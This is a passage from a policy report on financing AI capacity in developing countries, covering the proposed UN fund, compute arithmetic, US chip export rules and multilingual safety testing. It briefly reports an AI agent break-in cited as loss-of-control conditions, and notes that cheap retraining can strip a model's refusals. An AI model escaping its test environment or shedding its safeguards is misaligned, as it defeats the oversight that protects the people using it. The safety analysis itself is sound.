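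The worst shortage may be of experienced people in Africa. One lab at Kwame Nkrumah University in Ghana produced three of the six datasets in AI4D's first year, and those three received all 513 downloads. The lab's head contributed to Ghana's AI strategy, and the lab received a further grant to coordinate the other labs. It also works with Google and has €1.03 million in funding from the French embassy. The Global Center on AI Governance has a team of 13, who compile the Global Index, run an African observatory on AI, teach courses and help to lead the Cape Town hub.

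Donors like such teams because they are reliable, but each new grant takes up more of the teams' time. When the Cape Town hub asks one of these researchers to test a model, it competes with a ministry that wants help drafting a law and a network that wants a better crop dataset. FCDO's reviewers had this problem in mind when they warned about the limited capacity of African institutions, and IDRC has considered using larger intermediary organisations to manage the money. Intermediaries can take over the accounting, but they cannot quickly supply people who understand both machine learning and the country where a system will run. A donor who wants more safety testing in Africa may therefore do better to train a new team than to give another grant to an established one.

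## Who would pay for AI capacity worldwide

AI4D has labs in eleven African countries, so most developing countries would need another donor. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to suggest where the money might come from. His July 2025 report (A/79/966) describes what the poorest countries lack and how a global fund might pay for it.

### What the poorest countries need first

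Guterres's five tiers of AI maturity also indicate who is likely to pay for a country's next step.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, few experts, little usable data | Government revenue, philanthropy or aid |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Pilot projects, with basic compute in universities or government institutions | The same |
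| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or clusters, and some start-ups | Philanthropy, development banks and public-private partnerships |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI in business and public services | A similar mix, with more private money |
| 4, "AI developers" | Companies and laboratories that train large models | Mostly private investors |

Investors stay away from the bottom two tiers because they expect returns too low for the risk. Guterres therefore wants public and charitable money to pay for a "minimum irreducible" capacity that would take a country from tier 0 to tier 1. Such a country would need:

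- basic compute and storage, probably a small local system topped up with cloud services;
- usable data, including data in local languages;
- people who can deploy AI and adapt existing models;
- pre-trained models that they can reuse;
- a national strategy with a phased plan;
- a national AI centre to manage shared equipment, lead training and take part in talks on standards.

Our university lab could help with the first four. Guterres also wants legislators and regulators to learn enough to write effective rules, which is a form of safety capacity. But his minimum does not specifically include a team to test AI systems or respond to incidents.

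He expects this minimum to be similar everywhere at first. If so, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would need roughly as much as Chad, with about 20 million. The smallest states would do better to share equipment, which the regional pools of processors proposed at Bridgetown would allow.

According to the World Bank, in June 2025 low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent space to customers, and lower-middle-income countries had 5%. The Bank notes that compute is easy to trade across borders, and advises governments to weigh the costs of building their own data centres. A ministry in Chad, for example, could rent processors abroad this year instead of waiting for a building and a reliable power supply. But renting has its own risk: in *Financing the AI Triad*, Velasco and Adan (2026) warn that poorer countries could become locked into technological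 dependency.

### How much money already exists

Guterres did not give a total for existing finance, but he mentioned two large announcements from early 2025. A summit in Kigali resolved to create a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, and the European Union launched €200 billion of AI investment, mainly for Europe. If fully funded, the African fund would be twenty times the size of the one Guterres later requested. He cautioned that many announcements were still preliminary and that several had no clear source of money.

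Existing finance is also spread unevenly. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. Guterres calculated that even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, recent announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states elsewhere.

The UN already has pooled funds that support digital projects, but its AI Advisory Body found that such funds have little expertise in AI and do not always pay national governments directly. One such fund has five UN bodies as participating organisations, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). A health ministry that wanted the fund's help would probably have to work through one of those bodies.

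### The proposed Global Fund

In the 2025 report, Guterres proposed a fund with initial commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help a group of countries reach tier 1 and perhaps help some go further. Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money. Donors, UN bodies and recipients would sit on a steering committee, and independent experts would assess the projects.

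He set a target of $3 billion, the top of that range, in New Delhi in February 2026. He described it as less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The fund would cost about 0.4% of that.

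This comparison makes the fund look easier to pay for than it is, because the companies expect to earn their money back and donors to the fund do not. A better comparison is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which Guterres uses as a model. It has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, or a little under $3 billion a year. He is therefore asking donors for about another year's worth of Global Fund spending while Britain and the United States are cutting aid.

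Divided equally among the 92 vulnerable states, $3 billion would come to about $33 million each, or $8 million a year for four years. That could support dozens of labs like the University of Rwanda's, or one national centre with its own cluster. But Guterres wants the fund to be time-limited, and countries would still have to pay for electricity and replace worn-out processors after it closed. A country that could not afford those costs might slip back to tier 0.

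No government or foundation had publicly committed the $3 billion by the end of the Bridgetown summit in November. Before the summit, Head Topics reported that calls to action and pledges were expected. Afterwards, Berliner Zeitung reported that the hosts wanted initial commitments of around $3 billion but named no donors in their closing statement. The fund was still a proposal sixteen months after Guterres published his report. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* nevertheless lists the relevant milestone in the Compact as complete, because the governments had asked only for a report on options.

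### Other ways to raise the money

Guterres suggested several ways to raise money beyond ordinary donations. One was for large technology platforms to voluntarily contribute 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower rate. He took inspiration from a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But the ticket charge took almost twenty years to raise less than the AI fund's initial target, and companies could stop their voluntary payments whenever profits fell.

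Donors could also raise money early through AI development bonds. In the model Guterres cites, governments make binding pledges to pay for vaccines over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, so the vaccine alliance Gavi can spend the money straight away. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. It suits vaccines because a child vaccinated today may stay protected for decades. Guterres thinks bonds would suit large data centres, but their processors may be outdated in about five years, when donors could still have 15 years of payments to make. Bonds would make more sense for training people or for a data centre's building and power supply.

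Another option is to cancel a country's debt if it spends the same amount on AI. Guterres says this would give the country immediate fiscal relief. The relief would be limited, because a government that no longer owed $50 million but had to spend $50 million on AI would have no extra money for other needs, such as nurses. It would be better off only if it valued the AI project more than whatever else it would have bought.

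He also recommends performance-based grants, which release money when a country meets agreed targets. These grants would discourage waste, but targets that count trained staff or installed processors would not show whether patients or farmers benefited.

Some of his proposals need less money. Funders could compare plans on a shared platform to avoid paying for the same project twice. Companies could offer cloud credits, training or data through a matching service where governments request what they need. As an example of useful help without direct funding, he cites a German course for officials and says that over 87% of its graduates have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. The figure is hard to take literally, because one official rarely implements a national strategy. Governments that send officials on the course may also have been planning a strategy already.

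### The network of training centres

A network of centres is the part of Guterres's plan that has progressed furthest. In 2025 he invited governments to set up centres for exchange and cooperation and to link them through the UN. Saudi Arabia and Kenya promoted the idea at an event in New York that September, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* (2025). WAM reported that the network had 27 centres of excellence in five regions by November 2026.

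The network is meant to coordinate work and help universities, companies and governments share equipment and expertise. It can start without the $3 billion because governments offer their own centres. But a country with few experts and little money is unlikely to host a centre, so its officials would have to train abroad.

### What individual suppliers offer

Other governments and foundations have made offers of their own without waiting for the UN fund.

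| Supplier | Amount announced | What it would supply | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No budget in the launch announcements; 5,000 training places | A new international organisation, training and seminars | AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" |
| United States | No total in the 2025 order | Chips, cloud services and models, with export finance | American leadership and less dependence on rivals' technology |
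| United Arab Emirates | $1 billion | Technology, finance and partnerships in Africa | Fairer growth, and a stronger position for the Emirates in AI |
| Gates Foundation | $1 billion | Wider access to AI | AI that reduces inequality |

China's World AI Cooperation Organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, open to "extensive consultation" and "shared benefits". Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that they include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia and Brazil.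 More than 140 countries had co-sponsored China's capacity-building resolution at the UN in 2024, so most of them did not become founding members, though governments usually find it easier to co-sponsor a resolution than to join an organisation.

Xi Jinping, China's president, called the organisation a response to the "Global South", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that he announced the training places a day after the signing. Divided among the 92 vulnerable states, they would come to about 54 each. That could help a small civil service considerably, but a training place can mean anything from a short seminar to months of technical study.

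Donald Trump established the American export programme in July 2025 with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Under the order, groups of companies propose packages of hardware, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers. American agencies can support these packages with loans, guarantees, investment and feasibility studies. The programmes that Michael Kratsios announced in New Delhi serve the same policy. The United States and India also signed a declaration there favouring an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. A buyer may get a good system on reasonable terms, but a loan is much less generous than a grant of the same size.

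The same caution applies to the Emirati offer announced in PM Global's *UAE launches 1 billion AI for Development initiative* (2025). The Abu Dhabi Exports Office, which usually helps foreign buyers pay for Emirati goods and services, leads the initiative. Some of the $1 billion will therefore probably be loans to African borrowers.

The Gates Foundation mostly gives grants, so its $1 billion may be worth more to recipients than the same amount in loans. AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026) reported the pledge in September, giving the headline figure in Singapore dollars ($1.2 billion). The pledge equals a third of the UN fund's target, but the Bridgetown hosts named no donors two months later, so the foundation apparently intends to spend the money through its own programmes.

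### How this compares with spending on frontier safety

There is no reliable worldwide total for spending on frontier safety or AI capacity-building, but figures from three funders give a rough idea of public and philanthropic spending on frontier safety. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that its funding was about £66 million a year (roughly $90 million). Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own institute in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. Together these come to around $135 million a year.

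The Emirati and Gates pledges total $2 billion. If both funders spent it within ten years, they would average at least $200 million a year. Capacity-building therefore seems to attract more public and philanthropic money than frontier safety, but the evidence is weak. The safety figures leave out several governments and foundations, and the capacity figures are promises that may include loans. Neither total includes what companies spend on testing their own models or on selling AI in developing countries.

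Some spending, such as money for a course that teaches a regulator to test frontier models in Swahili, belongs in both totals, so adding them could count it twice.

Even a small share of the UN fund could pay for a lot of this overlapping work. If donors provided the full $3 billion and 5% of it went to testers and incident response teams, the 92 vulnerable states would each have about $400,000 a year for four years. In many of these states, that could pay for several specialists. These specialists could check the systems their government planned to buy and report serious failures, but they would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased American model.

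### Whether rivalry brings more money and more safety

Rivalry probably increases the number of offers. China proposed its organisation three days after Trump signed the export order in July 2025, and both governments present themselves as partners for developing countries. But the timing does not prove that the order prompted the proposal. KBC reported that Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, two years before the American order.

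It is harder to show that rivalry increases total funding. The American and Chinese governments have announced sales support and training, but neither is known to have promised money to the UN fund. A government that wants credit may prefer to fund a programme under its own name. Guterres also warned that competing funds could duplicate administration and expertise.

Competition could help recipients even if the total stayed the same. If an American and a Chinese company both want to equip Indonesia's hospitals, the Indonesian government can ask for a lower price or free training. A small island state with few patients and no strategic importance has less to bargain with. Export finance will tend to go to countries that can repay, so the tier 0 countries would still need grants.

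A country can join one supplier's organisation and still support frontier safety elsewhere. Kazakhstan is a founding member of the Chinese organisation and also signed the Norwegian-Finnish call for control of frontier models. Such overlap makes rivalry less damaging than if every government had to choose a side.

Several offers mention safety, but mostly as an aim. China wants AI to be "safe", and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to InfoCom. The published plans reserve none of the 5,000 places for people learning to test models. The American order includes security measures for the AI systems in an export package. These could protect a hospital from hackers but would not show whether the model gave dangerous advice in the local language. The Emirati and Gates announcements emphasise growth and access.

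Buyers may have to ask for more protection. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said in Bridgetown that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, the UN News Service reported. She wanted this to be "a condition of the sale", and agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She might get such terms if a supplier offered them to win the sale from a competitor. But Barbados is a small customer, and a supplier could also compete by offering a cheaper system with fewer safeguards.

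## Whether wider access to compute and skills raises catastrophic risk

Capacity-building could make a global catastrophe more likely. This is a larger worry than a supplier's weak safeguards, which mainly endanger its own customers. If more organisations can train or modify powerful models, governments have more developers to oversee, and a single careless developer could cause a disaster. More people could also misuse a model, for example to break into hospital networks. Developers who face more rivals may also shorten their testing to stay ahead.

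How far an aid grant adds to these dangers depends on what its recipients can do with the hardware and training it buys.

### How far aid-funded chips would go

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual additions and multiplications). An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second when it runs at 40% of its maximum speed, which is realistic for a large training run. At that rate, a hundred H100s would need about 7.9 years to reach the EU's threshold, and a thousand would need about 289 days.

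Training a frontier model takes much more compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of. A thousand H100s would need about 40 years to do the same. The estimate relies largely on public statements from xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague, but even if the true figure were half as large, 1,000 H100s would need about 20 years. Developers may well have used more compute for models released since.

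The calculation assumes that every chip works on one model day and night, and that the connections between chips are fast enough to keep them busy. A shared university cluster would fall short of this. Newer chips would train models faster, though companies' headline figures exaggerate by how much. The partners behind a planned commercial AI cloud in South Africa claim 7.2 exaflops (7.2 × 10^18 operations a second) from 400 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which would make each chip about 18 times as fast as an H100 at peak speed. But tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* points out that the partners did not state the numerical precision, and chips score much higher on lower-precision arithmetic. If a B300 actually trains a model two to three times as fast as an H100, the 400 chips would do roughly the work of 1,000 H100s.

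AI4D's main investment in hardware is the Africa Compute Initiative's cluster at the University of Cape Town. In *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026), the university promises to turn African researchers into "creators of frontier AI". The announcement doesn't give the number of chips, but the budget of CAD 8.4 million (about US$6 million) allows a rough estimate. Nvidia and Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, plan a $700 million programme of data centres with 15,000 chips, according to Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US $ 700m AI data centre rollout*. That is about $47,000 per chip, including the buildings. At this price, the whole Cape Town grant would buy about 130 chips.

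The grant will probably pay for fewer than 130 H100s, because it also has to cover cloud services and research, though Cape Town saves money by using a data centre it already has. Even if the university ran 130 H100s on a single model for the full three years of the grant, it would reach only about half of the EU's threshold, and the 300 people it hopes to serve by the third year could not use the cluster during that time. Researchers in Cape Town may do excellent work with this cluster, but they could not use it to build a frontier model.

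Other programmes offer more modest help. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which works with partners in Africa, Italy and the G7, offered 120 African ventures six months of mentoring and access to chips and cloud services, according to Opportunities for Africans (2025). CSIR's *Retired supercomputers power Africa's problem-solver pipeline* describes a South African project that gives universities across the continent parts from retired supercomputers. The parts are useful for teaching, but they come from machines that large laboratories have replaced with faster ones.

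### University clusters, national pools and frontier data centres

Politicians use "AI capacity" for facilities some of which are several hundred times larger than others. The table treats every chip as an H100 and assumes that each facility uses all its chips for one model.

| Facility | Chips | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster (high estimate for Cape Town) | 130 | 6 years | 305 years |
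| Cassava's first delivery, in South Africa | 3,000 | 96 days | 13 years |
| India's national pool | 38,000 | 8 days | 1 year |
| Part of a large Gulf data centre | 100,000 | 3 days | 145 days |

A university computing cluster is too small to create another frontier AI developer for governments to oversee, and it will not lead any AI company in California to rush a release.

National pools are harder to judge. India's government said in late 2025 that its pool had about 38,000 processors. They vary in type, and private cloud companies run them at different sites and rent them to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. They would be hard to combine for one training run, so the table overstates the pool's power. But the government could reserve 5,000 good chips in one place for a favoured company, which could then pass the EU's threshold in about two months. Oversight would become a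 real concern, because the company would be a new, state-backed developer of large models.

Even so, such a model would probably be well behind the frontier. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Anthropic used 3.4 × 10^25 operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. A country that trained a similar model in 2027 would gain experience and some independence, but its model would add little to the danger that existing models already pose.

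The worry applies most clearly to the Gulf. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 plan a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, enough for several hundred thousand chips. A developer could train a frontier model there, and a foreign spy could try to steal its weights. A government with such a site might also decide to compete in frontier AI itself. But the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are rich and pay for their own data centres, so what might happen in Abu Dhabi is a poor reason to oppose aid for university labs. Supporters would also be wrong to defend every kind of compute partnership by citing the small size of Cape Town's cluster.

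The number of large models will grow quickly with or without aid. Extrapolating from current trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of developers will be smaller, because one company can train several of these models. Clusters like Cape Town's would need about 60 years to train one, so they will not contribute to this growth.

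Better training methods could weaken this reassurance. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^23 in five years, and 130 H100s could train it in ten weeks. Universities could then build models that regulators now consider risky. But if developers keep releasing open-weight models, people will have been able to download equally capable ones for years by then, so a university that trained its own would add little to the risk.

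### What people can do with little compute

Open-weight models are a more immediate concern because their developers have already paid for the training. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind the best closed models overall. The gap could be longer for a particular dangerous skill, especially if developers remove hazardous material before they release a model. But the short overall gap means that governments cannot rely for long on keeping an ability inside a few companies.

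Modifying such a model takes little compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of text. Retraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of medical advice in Hausa would therefore take about 4 × 10^18 operations, less than a two-millionth of the EU's threshold. Eight H100s could finish in under half an hour. Removing the model's refusals might take a similar amount of compute, so limits on the size of clusters would not prevent it.

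Biology is another exception. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, since cancelled, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, compared with 10^26 for other models. Our 130 chips could reach 10^23 in about three weeks. Most biological models are useful for medicine, and some of Cape Town's future users want to do biomedical research. But this is the only kind of training for which a university cluster is large enough to merit attention as a possible catastrophic risk.

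#### Whether aid adds to existing access

Aid gives many honest researchers computing power they lack. The UN Development Programme's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* analysed data on 11,000 data scientists who belong to Zindi, an African network. It reports that only 5% had adequate access to computing power and only 1% had powerful chips on their own premises. Many developers rent computing power from foreign cloud companies, but Egypt Independent reports that this is expensive and that sending data between regions takes longer.

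Renting chips can also be impossible for reasons other than price. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) lists payment systems incompatible with those of cloud providers, volatile exchange rates and strict laws on where data may be stored. A doctoral student in Niger, for example, may be unable to rent a chip because the cloud company rejects her bank card.

These barriers probably do much less to stop someone who intends serious harm. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the Hausa retraining would cost about $9, or perhaps a few hundred dollars with failed attempts. A criminal group with money abroad or an intelligence service can pay that, and would have little reason to use a university account linked to somebody's name and employer.

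Aid could give an insider with few resources the means to cause harm. For example, a student might use a quarter of the cluster, or 30 chips, for a month to run many copies of an open-weight model that search for weaknesses in banks' computers. Renting that much compute would cost about $65,000 at the same price, which few students could afford. This risk is real but small, and the university can reduce it by monitoring how people use the cluster.

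AI4D supported 19 students in its first year, while Zindi's network alone had 11,000 data scientists, so the programme barely changed the number of people who can retrain a model. What students learn probably affects the risk more than how many there are. Research on nuclear assistance linked weapons programmes more closely to help with making fuel than to help with reactors, and an AI donor could likewise take most care over the few courses that combine AI with dangerous biology or computer attacks. The red-teaming workshops at the Cape Town hub are among these courses, but defenders need the same training, and a regulator needs people who know how to break a model's protections in order to test them.

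Aid like AI4D's therefore seems to add very little to catastrophic risk. Nobody appears to have measured misuse at aid-funded facilities, so this judgement is based on arithmetic and on how easily people can already get open models and rent chips.

### American export controls since 2025

The United States has much more influence than any aid agency over where powerful chips go. Nvidia has 93% of the world market for graphics processors, according to an analyst quoted by Intelligent CIO Africa, and American law covers its chips even after they leave the country.

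The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited most countries to the equivalent of nearly 50,000 H100s through 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s would not have counted towards the limit and would have needed only a notification. American officials said most orders from universities and medical institutions were smaller than that. So even a government that wanted worldwide controls treated a purchase 13 times the size of our Cape Town estimate as low-risk.

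The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Older controls stayed in force, so exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, including Vietnam and Pakistan (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

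In 2026 the US government first relaxed these controls for two important buyers. In January it began to review sales of some chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). In July it let the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. G42 qualified for 270 days, after which it must become a "U.S. company" or apply again (Mondaq, *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, 2026). The Commerce Department cited the Emirates' help against Iran and its investment in the United States (The Straits Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items*), as well as its commitment to prevent misuse of American technology. A poor country could not easily offer the first two.

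#### The rule of November 2026

The American government then tightened controls again. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been renting them abroad, including in Southeast Asia. This is the best evidence that data centres in developing countries can spread compute to people the government wants to exclude. It concerns commercial data centres and large companies, not university labs.

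The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre in any country will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between connected sites.

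Developing countries now fall into four groups.

- Most of them, including Kenya, Ghana and South Africa, can still import advanced chips without a licence for ordinary use.
- Vietnam, Pakistan and a number of others were already under the older controls and still need a licence.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, along with Singapore, now need a licence for every shipment of these chips unless the recipient belongs to a company based in the United States. American officials think that buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on to China.
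- Some of the world's poorest countries are on the restricted list itself, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives in full. It includes Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan, Yemen and Zimbabwe. Officials presume that they will refuse direct sales to these countries.

The exemption for American companies will push local users towards foreign clouds. A university in Jakarta that wants eight H100s needs a supplier willing to apply for a licence, but an American cloud company in the same city can import thousands and file monthly reports instead. The government also abolished the exception for small orders, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Restoring it for universities would do little to help China if officials checked for buyers placing many small orders.

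The restricted list covers countries under American arms embargoes, so a health researcher in Kinshasa faces the same presumption of refusal as a Russian weapons laboratory, although no one has suggested that the Congo is close to training a frontier model. Shared facilities could help such researchers. A few hours on Cape Town's cluster would fall far below the remote-access limit, though the university would still have to check other sanctions laws.

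Countries that need no licence still face more paperwork. A supplier must now find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping anything, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Large cloud companies have lawyers to handle this, but a small operator in Lusaka may find that suppliers prefer other customers.

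The rule leaves a large gap in protection against catastrophe. American officials want to stop rival states from using AI for weapons, espionage and disinformation, so they mostly check where a customer is headquartered. A company from an unrestricted country could rent 10,000 chips and train a dangerous model without triggering the remote-access limit. The rule also does not stop someone from modifying an open-weight model on a handful of chips.

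The US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips may not last in its present form. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, and Congress has not passed a bill meant to extend the bureau's powers to remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

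### Checks at shared facilities

A university can check its users more precisely than an export official can. In Cape Town, researchers will log in with credentials from their home institutions, which links each job to a real person. But the system depends on every partner university to close the accounts of people who leave and to notice stolen passwords.

The managers had not yet settled who would get access when they held a workshop in May 2026. Thwani (2026), in *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*, reports that participants discussed several kinds of fairness, such as equal waiting times and equal access across institutions, but does not mention misuse. The focus on fairness is understandable for a facility with too few chips for its applicants, but managers can use the same records to check both whether access is fair and whether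 anyone is abusing it.

Katten, a law firm, advises commercial data centres to screen customers and their owners, ask what they will use the chips for, ban resale, and keep the right to audit or suspend them. It also suggests adding up the compute that each group of customers uses. Most of this would work at a university with small changes:

- Each project would have a named supervisor and a one-page description of its purpose.
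- Staff would review any project that used more than 10^22 operations, which is about two days of work for 130 H100s and a thousandth of the EU's threshold.
- A biosafety committee would look at any plan to train a model on data about dangerous viruses or toxins, whatever its size.
- The university would keep records of who used which chips, and could suspend an account while it investigated a complaint.

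These checks would catch a student who used a quarter of the cluster for a month, but they would be much worse at catching someone who spent half an hour retraining a model to stop refusing requests, because that job looks like ordinary retraining. Staff could inspect everyone's data and models, but this would be slow and intrusive, and a determined user could do the same work on a rented server. Since the university plans to hire only four extra technical staff, it should concentrate its checks on large jobs and dangerous biology.

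National compute pools need firmer rules because their users could train much larger models. A government that subsidises the chips could require companies to report any training run above 10^25 operations and to let outsiders test the model before release. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. These disclosures would help officials find unusually large clusters, but not learn what people use them for.

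Operators of frontier-scale data centres also have to protect models from theft, which requires vetted staff and strong computer security. The host government needs inspectors who can understand what they find, and few developing countries have them. A country that wants a data centre of this size should train inspectors before the chips arrive, and a donor could reasonably pay for that training even if it would never pay for the chips.

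## Whether frontier safety work protects people in developing countries

Companies abroad build and test almost all the frontier models that people in developing countries use. For example, a nurse in Uganda might ask a chatbot in Swahili about a drug dose. A developer in California might have tested the underlying model, while a start-up in Kampala built the chatbot and a hospital decided to let her use it. Some of the developer's safety work will protect her whatever the start-up and the hospital do, but some of it may not protect her.

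### What carries over from the developer's tests

Of all frontier safety work, protection against the most severe harms carries over best to developing countries. If a developer holds back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, people in those countries are as safe from it as people in San Francisco. The same applies to work that keeps AI agents inside their test environments. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, said in September 2026 that three conditions could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Speaking after the Hugging Face break-in, he said all three had come together in a real system that summer, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). A developer that removes one of these conditions in its own laboratory protects banks in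 Kampala as well as in London.

Safety training also carries over, because it changes the model's parameters and everyone who runs the model uses the same ones. Developers may also use safeguards outside the model, such as scanning requests for signs of misuse or suspending suspicious accounts. These safeguards apply to the chatbot in Kampala only if it sends its users' questions to the developer's servers. If the start-up runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it has to set up its own filters. Retraining the model on local medical text can also unintentionally weaken its safety training.

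The hospital has to take much of this on trust. According to The Next Web (2026), the Panel noted in its first annual report that the companies building AI still run many of the safety assessments, and warned that poorer countries risk being unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on. The hospital can read the results the developer publishes, but these are unlikely to cover drug doses in Swahili.

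The Panel's second brief, on AI capacity-building, came out the day before the Bridgetown summit. Xinhua reported that the Panel's members want guardrails on frontier models before and during deployment, and that they think countries can avoid many risks by using narrower systems. For instance, a tool that only reads chest scans cannot help anyone plan a cyberattack. But it can still misread a scan, so a hospital would need to test it on local patients.

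### How much protection depends on language

The Panel found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, according to UNIN. Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member at the University of Pretoria, said models work much worse, and may be less safe, in African languages, Caribbean creoles and others. He also said that more than 1,000 of these languages already have the foundations needed to close the gap, Noroeste reported.

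Safeguards are weaker in some languages than in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in early 2025 in which government testing bodies measured the difference. They started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and resistance to manipulation. Some prompts were harmless, which helped to show whether a model refused too much. The testing bodies then produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in nine other languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu.

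Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model labelled each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the labels. Where the human and model labels differed, the human label counted.

Vij and colleagues found that, for both models, every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. A gap of that size can mean many more failures. If a model gives 90 acceptable answers out of 100 in English and 78 in another language, the result is still within that range, but unacceptable answers more than double, from 10 to 22.

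Part of the gap may reflect the models' poor language skills rather than weak safeguards, because answers had to be relevant as well as safe, and the models produced more incoherent text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The institutes also ran the test only once in each language, with few annotators and some awkward translations. But Swahili has more digital text than most African languages, so the gap may well be wider in Luganda, which many Ugandans speak. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for 2026 frontier models.

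Automated scoring could hide some of these failures. Developers often use one model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025, this kind of grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. A developer that tests its model in Swahili without hiring a Swahili speaker may therefore miss faults that the nurse would notice.

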